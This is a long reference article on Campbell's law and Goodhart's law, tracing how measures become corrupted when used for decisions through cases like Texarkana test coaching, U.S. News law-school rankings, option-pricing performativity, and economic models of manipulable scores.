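# Campbell's law, reactive measures and performative prediction

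## What does Campbell's law claim?

Campbell's law is a proposition in social science that when people use a number to make decisions, such as who gets paid or which programme survives, the number tends to become less trustworthy and the work it is meant to measure tends to suffer. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell formulated the law in the 1970s. One of his cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, where private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons to teach children who had fallen behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the children the answers to items on the final test. According to Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the contractors replied that the agreed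 goal was a higher score on that one test, but most observers still thought it a scandal.

Campbell generalised from cases like this one. The more a society uses a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws. The first concerns the indicator, as when the Texarkana scores no longer reflected what the children had learned. The second concerns the work being measured, as when lesson time went into memorising answers. Either can happen alone. A clerk who alters a figure at the end of the year corrupts the indicator without changing the work. A teacher who drops every untested subject distorts the schooling, even if each pupil earns the score honestly.

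This reference uses "measure" for what Campbell called an "indicator", a number that stands for a quality nobody can observe directly, such as how much a child knows or how well a police force does its job. The stakes of a measure are what the measured party gains or loses by it. Campbell illustrated why stakes matter by comparing the vote count and the census in Chicago. People there distrusted the vote count, despite the elaborate precautions protecting it, and trusted the census, which had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them, whereas politicians had made no use of the census until recently. For decades they had even ignored the constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each census.

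### Campbell's examples

Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The anecdotes also differ in what they show.

His police example is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, which some jurisdictions used to judge their departments. Campbell relied on a 1966 study by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Officers could leave a complaint unrecorded, or record it only after they had solved the crime, and they were hard to catch because no independent record of complaints existed. These practices falsified the rate, but plea bargaining did more harm because it also changed the sentences that courts handed out. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.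 The perverse result was that burglars got less punishment the more crimes they admitted to.

Achievement tests show something else. Campbell had no quarrel with the tests as such, which he thought might well be valuable indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence. They lost their value once the scores became the goal of the teaching. The same test with the same questions can therefore be a good measure in one school and a poor one in the next, and an inspection of the questions alone will not reveal which. Campbell also passed on rumours of subtler tricks in remedial programmes. One was to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Another was to enrol only the lowest scorers. Some of them had merely had a bad day and would do better next time without any teaching, a statistical effect called regression to the mean. (Later researchers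 have measured how far scores can rise without learning.)

In some of Campbell's cases, every figure may have been true. An employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled got hasty interviews and poor placements. When it counted people placed in jobs instead, the staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. The literature on Soviet industry describes the same pattern. Before planners set quantitative production goals, the weight, number and money value of a factory's products had all been useful summaries of its productivity. A nail factory given a weight target would make its largest nails, while one given a target for the number of items would make its smallest. Factories given a money target made a single product to avoid stopping to retool. As a result, the country had a surplus of unneeded goods and a shortage of needed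 ones.

The grimmest case is the body count in Vietnam, which began as an attempt to improve measurement. Early in the war, the South Vietnamese and American militaries issued estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could verify and that Campbell found unbelievably large. A reform replaced them with a count of the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield, which was more conservative and easier to check. The military then used the count to evaluate particular battalions, and higher officers pressed field commanders to score well. This was a guerrilla war in which people of both sexes and many ages took part, and fighters were hard to tell from villagers. Campbell wrote that Lieutenant William Calley was collecting bodies for the weekly report when he took part in the massacre of civilians at My Lai, but he offered no evidence for this account of Calley's motives. Whatever those motives were,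 a number that is hard to falsify can still do harm if the people being measured can raise it by doing the wrong thing.

### What a measure in use can change

These cases are easier to compare if we separate three things that can change when a measure comes into use. The reading is the number itself, the quality is whatever the number stands for, and the relation is how well differences in the reading track differences in the quality.

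Police who leave complaints out of their records lower the crime figures without reducing crime. This is gaming, which means improving a number without improving the quality it is supposed to measure.

The quality being measured can also change, sometimes for the better. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Campbell examined a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, after which the state's yearly traffic deaths fell from 324 to 284. He listed publicity among the rival explanations that an evaluator of such a campaign has to consider. If a state had never published its death toll, publishing it might reduce deaths without any crackdown. The toll would then fall because the roads had become safer, which would not count as corruption. At the employment office, by contrast, the measure made the work worse, because interviews became hasty.

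Campbell's best example of a change in the relation between an indicator and what it measures is the German divorce law of 1900. The divorce rate shifted markedly when the law changed, but Campbell thought it unlikely that marital harmony, or even the stability of marriages, had improved. He thought the divorce rate had instead become a less valid indicator of discord and separation. Legislation caused this change, not a reward for a lower rate. He used the case to warn that governments that watch an indicator may come to legislate changes in the indicator alone.

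An inflated measure can still track the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose three schools would score 50, 60 and 70 under ordinary teaching. If all three coach their pupils for the test and gain 10 points each, the scores are too high, but the ranking and the gaps between schools are still correct. If only the weakest school coaches, and gains 25 points, its score of 75 puts it first. The average inflation is lower in the second case (about 8 points rather than 10), but the harm to anyone choosing a school is far greater. Scores can also rise because teaching has improved. An evaluator cannot tell from the scores alone which of these has happened, and so needs separate evidence of quality.

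Reactivity is the general term for all such responses, in which people or systems change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. It covers the driver who slows down after reading the death toll, the contractor who teaches the answers, and a law school that alters its admissions because a magazine ranks it. Gaming is the kind of reactivity that improves the number without improving the quality it is supposed to measure. Reactivity does not require stakes, since merely sitting a test can affect how someone does on the next one, an effect Campbell listed among the threats to a valid experiment.

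Performativity, a related idea, is the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. Campbell did not use the term, but he worried about a similar bandwagon effect in opinion surveys. If evaluators published the results, he expected later respondents to move towards the answers of earlier ones.

### Why a defender of measurement wrote it

Campbell supported measurement, although people often quote his law against measurement as such. His 1969 article opens by calling on the United States and other modern nations to try out social reforms as experiments, measure the results, and keep or discard each reform accordingly. In 1976 he still wanted a great increase in random assignment, the practice of deciding by lottery who enters a programme so that evaluators have a fair comparison group. The law was a warning to his own profession. He expected the problem it describes to get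 worse as quantitative evaluation became more common, and he thought evaluators had to solve it for their work to mean anything.

Campbell took his first recommendations from cases where someone had caught the corruption. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later experiment of the same kind. He wanted institutions to make such roles permanent. In 1969 he had already proposed that the political opposition should be free to add its own indicators, and that the basic records should be open to the public and subject to bipartisan audit. He also preferred several imperfect indicators to a single one. He acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted that multiple indicators would help, but Campbell did not answer this objection.

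Campbell also proposed lowering the stakes without changing the measure. He argued that evaluators should refuse to assess individual administrators, welfare clients or students, and should assess only policies that any competent administrator could adopt. He thought this was morally right, and admitted that it was also prudent, because people whose careers depend on an evaluation can sabotage it. He also argued that politicians should commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular remedy. They could announce that they would try one policy for five years and switch to another if nothing improved, so that a bad result would no longer threaten their jobs. Critics objected that a leader who shows so little faith in a programme guarantees a half-hearted effort, and Campbell conceded that the difficulty remained.

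He also wanted evaluators to listen to staff, clients and neighbours. When their judgement contradicted the figures, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understood why.

### Goodhart and Strathern

Goodhart's law, a better-known statement on the same theme, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by targeting the quantity of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that the oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he therefore remarked that an observed regularity "will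 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Campbell's own methods give some reason for caution about that observation. When a bank picks the most stable relationship on record, that stability is partly luck, so regression to the mean made some deterioration likely even without any pressure. This may not account for the whole breakdown, but it would make the chosen aggregates look worse than the rest.

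Goodhart's sentence is narrower than Campbell's. It concerns the relation between a measure and what it is meant to measure, and leaves out any damage to the process being controlled. But Goodhart also makes a point that is missing from Campbell's formula. The authorities who set a target want to show success too, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation by the parties they regulate.

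The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities. Strathern was following the accounting scholar Hoskin, whose *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) had already turned Goodhart's remark into a law that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

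The evidence suggests that Campbell came before Goodhart. A note in his 1976 paper records that he presented a version of it in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's remark, and his 1969 article already warns that indicators become "the goal of social action". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say only that Campbell's law "arguably" has precedence. Ridgway's essay and the studies of Soviet factories show that the observation itself is older than both men's versions.

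### A tendency without a threshold

Campbell qualified his claim with "more" and "apt", and limited his laws to "at least … the U.S. scene", although he thought the Soviet evidence suggested that the problem might be universal. Goodhart wrote "tend". Hoskin and Strathern dropped the qualification, and in their versions a target simply makes a measure bad. Campbell feared the use of figures in decisions, which other restatements leave out. The census takers he described had measured Chicago for decades without much trouble, whereas McIntyre (2000) compares Goodhart's law with the uncertainty principle in physics, on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it.

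As Campbell worded it, the law claims that the more a measure is used, the more pressure it comes under and the more distortion results. It does not specify how quickly distortion grows or when a measure stops being worth having. Some measures in his own material held up. Discussing Orlando Wilson's reorganisation of the Chicago police, Campbell commented that "not all measures are equally susceptible." Recorded petty thefts leapt because Wilson also reformed the bookkeeping, which brought in complaints that officers had previously ignored, but the murder figures hardly moved.

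The cost-of-living index is a harder case for the law. Campbell described it as a regular part of political decision-making, much like a vote, and said it had embarrassed the governments that published it. By his law it should have been under heavy pressure, yet he listed it with the census among the indicators that seemed relatively immune to distortion. The census is weak evidence of immunity, because he attributed its good reputation to its lack of use, but that explanation cannot apply to a price index in regular use. Something about how officials compile the index, or about who can influence it, must have protected it, and Campbell left it to future research to find out what.

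## How do people and institutions react to being measured?

Campbell worked mostly from anecdotes. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying a single measure, the ranking of American law schools that the magazine U.S. News & World Report has published annually since 1990. Their best-known article, *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), supports much of what Campbell feared. It also describes how a ranking can become more accurate because people act on it, an effect that Campbell's law leaves out.

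Espeland chose law schools after a former dean told her how strongly the rankings were affecting them. The rankings were still fairly new, so people with long careers could compare the schools before and after. She and Sauder interviewed deans, admissions and careers staff, professors and students, and drew on studies of business schools and undergraduate colleges for comparison. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021), a conversation with the organisation scholar José Ossandón, Espeland recalls that some people praised the project but would not let the researchers study their own school because they were anxious about the effects. The schools that agreed may therefore differ from those that refused. Interviews are good evidence of what administrators did and why, but much weaker evidence of how many applicants a change in rank will sway.

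Espeland and Sauder explained the schools' reactions by two mechanisms, commensuration and the self-fulfilling prophecy.

### One scale for unlike schools

Commensuration means making different kinds of things comparable by building and using a common metric. Kaidesoja (2022), in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*, describes how U.S. News did this with schools. The magazine chose indicators, standardised each school's values, weighted them, added them up and rescaled the total to a maximum of 100. In 2014, a school's reputation counted for 40%, the selectivity of its admissions for 25%, its graduates' success in finding work for 20% and its faculty resources for 15%. The magazine's staff chose these weights and included no indicator for teaching quality or for how well a school served its local community.

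U.S. News applied one formula to all law schools, including those that exist mainly to train lawyers for public service. In a ranking, one school can rise only if another falls, so a school can improve on every indicator and still drop because its rivals improved more. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, report that a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank or tier. Administrators knew that such small gaps were artefacts of the measurement, but also that students and legislators would act on them.

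### What the schools did

The rankings changed how law schools spent money. Because reputation scores came from a survey of academics and lawyers, many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for staff at other schools. Administrators told Espeland and Sauder that they would rather have spent the money on programmes, salaries or lower tuition, but most were afraid to stop unless other schools did too. One dean threw the brochures he received into the recycling, so much of this spending may not have improved the schools' scores. Many schools also shifted scholarships from students in financial need to students with high scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance test, because the ranking used the scores of each new class.

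Other reactions changed people's jobs. Careers staff spent more time finding out what every graduate was doing and less time counselling students or talking to employers. Some felt torn between advising a student to wait for a better job and advising them to take the first offer, which would count as employment when the statistics were due. Administrators who could not improve the figures risked dismissal. In the 2021 conversation, Espeland adds that universities now ask candidates for dean what they would do about the school's ranking or reputation. Sauder suspects that newer deans, who never knew the schools without rankings, question the rankings less.

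Institutions also gamed the measures. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, which raised the share of alumni who gave. Some schools encouraged or required professors to take their leave in spring, because the student-faculty ratio was calculated in the autumn. Others moved admitted students with low test scores into part-time or night programmes, where their scores would not count.

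The scholarships are harder to judge than the vouchers. A school that pays for higher scores does enroll students with higher scores, so the number is accurate. But poorer applicants lose out, because the formula does not count their need for aid.

### How a false difference can come true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction or description that becomes true, or truer, because people believe it and act on it. In an invented example, law schools A and B teach equally well and their students have the same median LSAT score, 162. An error in the data puts A a few places above B in the U.S. News ranking. Forty strong applicants with offers from both schools would have split evenly without the ranking, but now 25 choose A and 15 choose B. A's median rises to 163 and B's falls to 161. When U.S. News next collects its data, A has a real two-point lead on a measure used in the ranking, so it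 stays ahead even if the original error is gone.

The first ranking was wrong about the two schools and the second is right, although nobody has measured anything better in between. The schools have changed to fit the ranking. Normally a lead that came from luck would tend to shrink the next year, through regression to the mean. Here the applicants turn some of the luck into a lasting advantage, which may then attract employers and donors as well. (A ranking whose publication produces exactly the differences it shows would be what mathematicians call a fixed point.)

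The ranking now describes the students more accurately. But it may be no better a guide than before to how much a school teaches, because school A's teaching has not changed. Better classmates could improve the education a little, but the ranking would not show how much.

Evidence on the strength of this loop is mixed. The students whom Espeland and Sauder interviewed took rank seriously, and one of them defined prestige as the U.S. News list. But a later study, *The Decline & Fall of the US News Rankings*, found applicants "largely indifferent to changes in a school’s US News ranking", according to Tipping the Scales' *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants’ Choices, Study Finds*. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) quotes the study's suggestion that schools might give the rankings less weight in their decisions.

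If that is right, the loop is weak at the step where applicants respond to rankings, and accidental gaps of a few places should fade. But the finding concerns only changes in rank, and an applicant who ignores a school's slide from 20th to 23rd may still prefer it to one that has been 60th for a decade. The study also does not show that schools stopped reacting. A dean who fears losing applicants will move scholarship money whether or not applicants are paying attention.

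### Models that change their markets

Sociologists of finance have described similar loops in markets, which they call performativity. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing it, such as "I apologize". Uskali Mäki objects in *Performativity: Saving Austin from Mackenzie* that the newer use blurs the difference between constituting a fact and causing one. The objection is a good one, and the causal sense is what matters for rankings and market prices. Saying that school A has better students gives it better students only if applicants respond by going there.

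Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, used the theory of option prices to distinguish several levels of performativity. An option is a right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price (the strike price) until a set date. The Black-Scholes model calculates what an option should cost from the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, meaning how widely its price swings.

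MacKenzie (2006) calls any practical use of a piece of economics generic performativity. Traders in Chicago, for example, carried printed sheets of theoretical option prices onto the trading floor. In effective performativity, the use also affects what happens in the market. At the strongest level, which he names Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the market more like the model. The sheets could have had that effect by leading traders to buy options selling below their theoretical prices and sell options selling above them, which pushes prices towards those on the sheets.

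*Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) gives another example. The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information, so no strategy should reliably beat the market after allowing for risk. Researchers testing the hypothesis sometimes found strategies that seemed to do so. Some of these researchers, or traders close to them, then put money into the strategies. Once enough people had done the same, the opportunities usually shrank or vanished, so tests that had contradicted the hypothesis helped to make it true.

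Using a model can also make it less true, which MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, distinguish this from an ordinary poor fit because people's use of the model produces the behaviour that contradicts it. MacKenzie's example is portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory in which a fund limits its losses by selling as the market falls. The calculation assumes that the fund's own sales will not move prices much. That is reasonable when few funds use the technique, but when many sell together, they deepen the fall and trigger more selling.

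In an article that Today in the Markets reposted, MacKenzie argued that portfolio insurance had become dangerous at that scale, and that the crash of October 1987 ended the period in which option prices followed Black-Scholes. The evidence for the change came from the economist Mark Rubinstein. Running the model backwards from an option's market price gives the volatility that would justify that price. If the model is right, options on the same share that differ only in strike price should all give the same volatility. In Rubinstein's tests they roughly did before the crash, but afterwards they showed a systematic discrepancy that traders call the volatility skew. If portfolio insurance made the crash worse, then people applying option theory helped to destroy the price pattern that the theory predicted, but it is uncertain how much worse portfolio insurance made the crash.

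Mixon (2009) gives reason to doubt parts of this history. He compared modern option prices with prices from before the model existed and found a volatility skew in both periods, so the crash cannot have created the skew from nothing. Overall price levels did move much closer to the model, which supports MacKenzie. But the main change came as soon as the Chicago options exchange opened, and a busy central exchange might have lowered prices whatever formula the traders used.

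Performativity may also explain too little. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that people always make markets by acting on ideas, so the weakest kind of performativity is true of every social practice and not very interesting. MacKenzie rejects as crude the opposite extreme, that any formula can make itself true if important enough people propose it. A trader who relied on an arbitrary formula would lose money to those who did not. The interesting cases lie in between, and each needs evidence that prices moved because of the model.

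Using the law-school ranking can apparently make the LSAT figures a better guide to where strong students go, and at the same time make the employment figures a worse guide to demand for a school's graduates if careers staff press students to accept the first job they are offered.

### Resistance, and the case for comparison

Some schools resist rankings. Espeland and Sauder report that in 2007 twelve colleges boycotted the U.S. News reputation survey and nineteen liberal-arts colleges promised to keep the magazine's rankings out of their advertising. Business schools had more freedom than law schools because half a dozen prominent rankings covered them, and each school could build its reputation around the one that suited it. Law schools had no real alternative to U.S. News, so the pressure that Espeland and Sauder found may come as much from the magazine's near-monopoly as from ranking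 itself.

The deans' early resistance failed because, as Espeland explains in the 2021 conversation, deans cannot control who applies or how applicants choose. As long as applicants read the rankings, their choices affect the next ranking and the dean has to respond. Kaidesoja gives a compatible explanation of why rankings have gained influence even as researchers have criticised them more. To people outside universities, a league table looks like the familiar tables of team sports, and they can use it to settle part of a hard decision.

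Readers also have good reasons for wanting a ranking. A law degree is expensive, and most applicants and their families know little about the schools first-hand. Defenders of the rankings say that the comparison is otherwise unavailable, and that it lets employers, alumni and state legislators hold schools to account. A school may also learn where it is weak. Espeland and Sauder accept that readers need comparative information. They recommend Jeffrey Stake's Ranking Game, an online tool in which users set their own weights for criteria such as campus beauty, affordability and reputation outside academia. Nobody can say how far the harm from the official ranking outweighs what its readers gain, because the interviews did not measure the two in common units.

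### The boycott of 2022 and after

In 2021 Espeland saw no sign that anyone would seriously disrupt the rankings. In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always ranked first, announced that it would stop giving U.S. News its data. Its dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the rankings were "profoundly flawed" and discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, need-based aid and working-class students, according to Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings*. More than 60 schools followed. Cornell and Chicago had their own criticisms but kept taking part, according to Georgetown University.

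U.S. News could rank the schools without their consent. It rebuilt the ranking around public data but kept its reputation surveys. In a letter of 2 January 2023, it told schools that it would give less weight to their reputation among academics and more to their graduates' outcomes. Spivey Consulting's *Official U.S. News Statement on Law School Rankings Methodology Changes* (2023) reproduces the letter. The table compares the 2014 weights that Kaidesoja gives with those that Above the Law's *End of an Era* (2026) lists for the current edition.

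| Component | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Admissions (test scores, grades, acceptance rate) | 25% | 10% |
| Outcomes (jobs and the bar exam) | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and other resources | 15% | 7% |

Not all of this followed from the boycott. An earlier revision had already cut the weight of admissions to 21%, as Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Updates Ranking Methodology* reports. But the schools did win some of what they wanted. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), U.S. News now gives full credit for graduates who go on to further study, and for those in full-time, long-term fellowships that are funded by the school and require a law degree or admission to the bar. An admissions consultant, Dan Lee, told The Harvard Crimson that the schools had managed to "collectively bargain" over the formula. This is a form of reactivity in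 which the measured parties change the measure. It may also have opened a new route for gaming, since a rich school can raise its employment figure by paying its own graduates, though this doesn't show that any school does so to gain rank.

The law schools that boycotted the U.S. News rankings lost little by leaving. TaxProf Blog found that their average reputation score among academics, on a scale that runs to 5, fell by 0.043 after the boycott, compared with less than 0.01 for other schools. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows that Stanford and Yale shared first place in all three editions that followed, while Harvard stayed between fourth and sixth. Yale fell to second, tied with Chicago, in April 2026. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* (2026) reports that 157 of 198 accredited schools responded to that year's survey.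 FindLaw explains that schools now respond only to confirm or correct the data, so the number of responses does not mean that the boycott had collapsed.

The new formula has made ranks less stable. In 2026 Miami and Louisville each rose 22 places and Cleveland State fell 15. Schools do not change that fast, so much of the movement must come from the formula and from chance differences between graduating classes. Unstable ranks should weaken the self-fulfilling loop, because a school that rises by luck may fall again before many applicants have acted on its higher rank.

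Reputations have moved much less. TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026) lists Berkeley as tied for 5th among academics but 16th overall, and Harvard as tied for 2nd but 6th overall. These gaps suggest that academics don't simply take their opinions from the published rank. In a 2026 survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58% of admissions officers said the rankings had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, compared with 51% in 2023 and 62% in 2025.

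The loop may also now run through the bar exam, which counts for 25% of the ranking. Test scores on entry count for only 5% directly, but Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, argues that bar exam success depends far more on the students a school admits than on its teaching. A school that attracts stronger applicants could therefore still rise a few years later without teaching any better. In Spivey Consulting's *U.S. News Significantly Reduces the Weight of LSAT/GRE & GPA*, one dean predicts that schools will put more effort into jobs and bar results and less into admissions numbers, though if Tobin is right, bar results are hard to separate from admissions.

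It is too early to know how this will turn out. The employment figures in the 2026 ranking are averages for the classes of 2023 and 2024. A full-time law degree takes three years, so most of those students enrolled in 2020 and 2021, before Yale withdrew. The first students admitted after the formula changed graduated in 2026, and on the present schedule the ranking will not include their employment figures until 2028.

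## When does a measure that can be gamed still carry information?

Campbell's law gives no rate at which a measure gets worse as people put more weight on it. Economists have since worked out such a rate for a simple model, and have found two cases in which gaming leaves a measure as informative as before. In all of these results, informativeness means the share of the variation in true quality that the score explains. It ranges from 0, where the score is no help in judging quality, to 1, where someone who sees the score and understands how people have responded to it can work out the quality exactly.

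### Inflation that everyone shares

In the simplest harmless case, coaching adds the same 10 points to every school's score, and a parent who knows this can subtract them to recover each school's natural level, the score it would get if nothing depended on the test. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, derives the same result from a game in which one person wants a favourable decision and another wants to make an accurate one. People distort their figures in proportion to their ability to do so. If everyone has the same ability, everyone distorts by the same amount, which the decision-maker anticipates and subtracts.

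A parent who only wants to rank the schools can skip the correction. But suppose an inspector decided, before the coaching began, to close any school that scores below 60. A school with a natural level of 52 now stays open because coaching lifts its score to at least 60. If the coaching started this year, every school will also seem to have improved since last year. In both cases the scores still contain the information, and the mistake is to read them on the old scale.

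Inflating scores can be expensive even when everyone's score rises equally. If all the law schools that mailed brochures to one another gained equally from it, they spent money and their order stayed the same.

### When high scores cost better parties less

Unequal inflation is harmless too if scoring high always takes better parties less effort or money. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic treatment, applied to education and wages. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer, a less able worker is worth 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. College teaches neither of them anything useful. A year of it costs the able worker 0.5 in effort and fees, and costs the less able worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of college and 1 to everyone else. The able worker enrols, because it costs 0.75 to gain 1. The less able worker does not, because it would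 cost 1.5 to gain 1. Employers can then identify the able workers perfectly by their education.

The requirement has to be demanding enough to deter one of the workers. If half a year of college earned the higher wage, both workers would enrol and the qualification would carry no information.

Economists call the condition behind this example single crossing. On a graph with schooling on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical, a curve can connect all the combinations that a worker finds equally good. The less able worker needs a larger raise for each extra year of schooling, so his curve is steeper and can cross the able worker's curve only once. If a higher score is worth the effort to one party, it is therefore worth it to every better party, so a better party never ends up with a lower score than a worse one. With many levels of quality, there is an equilibrium in which each level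 has its own score and the decision-maker can infer quality exactly. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that no other way of using the scores would then be more accurate.

Single crossing is a strong requirement because it must hold over the whole range of scores. It might fail if able students earn the early points easily but have better uses for their time than chasing the last few. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2022), in *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences*, analyse cases in which the curves cross twice. Up to some threshold of quality, each party's choice still reveals its quality. Above the threshold, levels of quality pair up and both levels in a pair choose the same score, so an observer can narrow a high score down to two levels but cannot tell which is right.

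A ceiling on the score also removes information. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* considers an informed person who faces a penalty for misrepresenting what he knows. In this model almost everyone exaggerates, and however large the penalty, some people with different things to report make the same highest claims. An exam has this problem if many candidates can reach full marks, because no correction can separate the good from the excellent when both score 100.

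### When gaming ability varies independently

In both harmless cases, knowing a party's quality is enough to predict how much it will inflate. Frankel and Kartik study what happens when it isn't, using a model in which

score = q + m·w·g

The decision-maker wants to know only the natural level, q, which gaming does not change. The decision weight, w, is how strongly the decision depends on the score. At w = 0.5, ten more points on the score raise the decision by five. Gaming ability, g, is how much a party's score rises for a given reward, and m, which is the same for everyone, is how easily the measure can be manipulated.

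Each extra point brings the party a benefit of w. Adding a point takes more effort the further the score is from its natural level, but this effort grows more slowly for a party with a high g. The party stops when the effort of adding another point would equal the benefit, which happens after m·w·g points. With m = 1 and w = 0.5, a party whose g is 20 adds 10 points.

Besides skill, gaming ability can include a website owner's budget for search-engine optimisation, a student's access to help studying for the test, or a seller's willingness to pay for fake reviews. A party can also have a high g simply because it cares more about the decision.

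Suppose four students apply to a college, with m and w both equal to 1. Two have a natural level of 50 and two have a natural level of 70. Within each pair, one student has no test preparation (g = 0) and the other has plenty (g = 20). Their scores are 50, 70, 70 and 90, and the college cannot tell whether a 70 comes from a strong student without preparation or a weak student with it. If all four had a g of 20, average inflation would double from 10 points to 20, but the scores would be 70, 70, 90 and 90, and the college could separate the strong students from the weak ones.

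In this model, the measure loses information because parties' ability to game it varies independently of their quality. Single crossing fails because the parties differ in both respects and the decision-maker sees only one number.

### How much information is left

The informativeness of the score follows from two standard quantities. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and the covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. Suppose that q and g are uncorrelated, so that parties who are good at gaming are on average neither better nor worse than the rest. Then

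Var(score) = Var(q) + m²·w²·Var(g)

Cov(score, q) = Var(q)

Informativeness is the squared correlation between the score and q. To get it, square the covariance and divide by the product of the two variances:

informativeness = Var(q)² / [Var(q) · Var(score)] = Var(q) / [Var(q) + m²·w²·Var(g)]

Dividing top and bottom by Var(q) gives

informativeness = 1 / (1 + k·w²), where k = m²·Var(g) / Var(q)

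Frankel and Kartik use the letter k for the square root of this quantity. The average of g does not appear, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the variances. For the four applicants, Var(q) and Var(g) are both 100, so k is 1 and the informativeness is 0.50.

The same steps give k·w² / (1 + k·w²) as the share of the variation in gaming ability that the score explains. The table uses k = 1, and its entries are calculated from the model, not measured on any real test.

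| Decision weight (w) | Variation in natural level explained | Variation in gaming ability explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This fits Campbell's wording better than Strathern's. The score gets worse the more the decision depends on it, as Campbell claimed, but there is no point at which it ceases to be a good measure. Because w is squared, the decline is slow at first. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score's informativeness by 0.20, and raising w from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by another 0.30. The score is perfectly informative at w = 0 only because nobody acts on it, so the most informative weight cannot be the best one to choose.

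The value of k depends on who is being compared as well as on the measure. If m doubles, k quadruples, and at w = 1 the informativeness drops from 0.50 to 0.20. Halving the spread of natural levels has the same effect. A test may therefore be a fair guide to all of a college's applicants but a poor guide to a shortlist of similar ones, even if the amount of coaching is the same in both groups.

The formula measures only how well a straight line predicts quality from the score, and a decision-maker can sometimes predict it better. At w = 0.5 the four applicants would score 50, 60, 70 and 80. The formula gives 0.80, but a college that knew the set-up could place every applicant correctly, because no weak student scores above 60. Real scores seldom have such gaps. If q and g are independent and each follows a bell curve, the straight line is the best possible prediction.

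The natural level may also be an imperfect guide to quality. Ball allows for this by treating quality as a separate variable correlated with the natural levels. If natural levels explain 60% of the variation in quality, and gaming ability is unrelated to both, an ungamed score has an informativeness of 0.60. When k and w both equal 1, gaming halves this to 0.30.

Finally, gaming ability and quality are often correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation among students, since a better-off family can provide both better preparation for college and more help with the test. They think a negative correlation is plausible among online sellers, because those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. With k and w both at 1, the informativeness is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation. This gives 0.75 when r is 0.5 and 0.25 when r is −0.5. If gaming has more weight and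 the correlation is negative, higher ratings can indicate lower quality. With k still at 1 and r at −0.5, products with higher ratings tend to be worse whenever w is above 2.

### Higher stakes and more observers

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, had already shown more generally that as the stakes rise, or as a measure becomes easier to manipulate, the score carries more information about gaming ability and less about natural levels. In the simple model, where quality q and gaming ability g are uncorrelated, the two shares always add up to 1, so when the share for quality falls, the share for gaming ability rises by the same amount.

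In the 2019 model, a party's reward depends on what observers conclude from its score, and nobody fixes w in advance. Observers who expect more gaming take the score less seriously, which weakens the incentive to game. In the uncorrelated case, this cannot fully cancel the effect of higher stakes. If the observers' extra doubts pushed gaming back to its old level, the score would be as reliable as before, and they would have no reason for those doubts.

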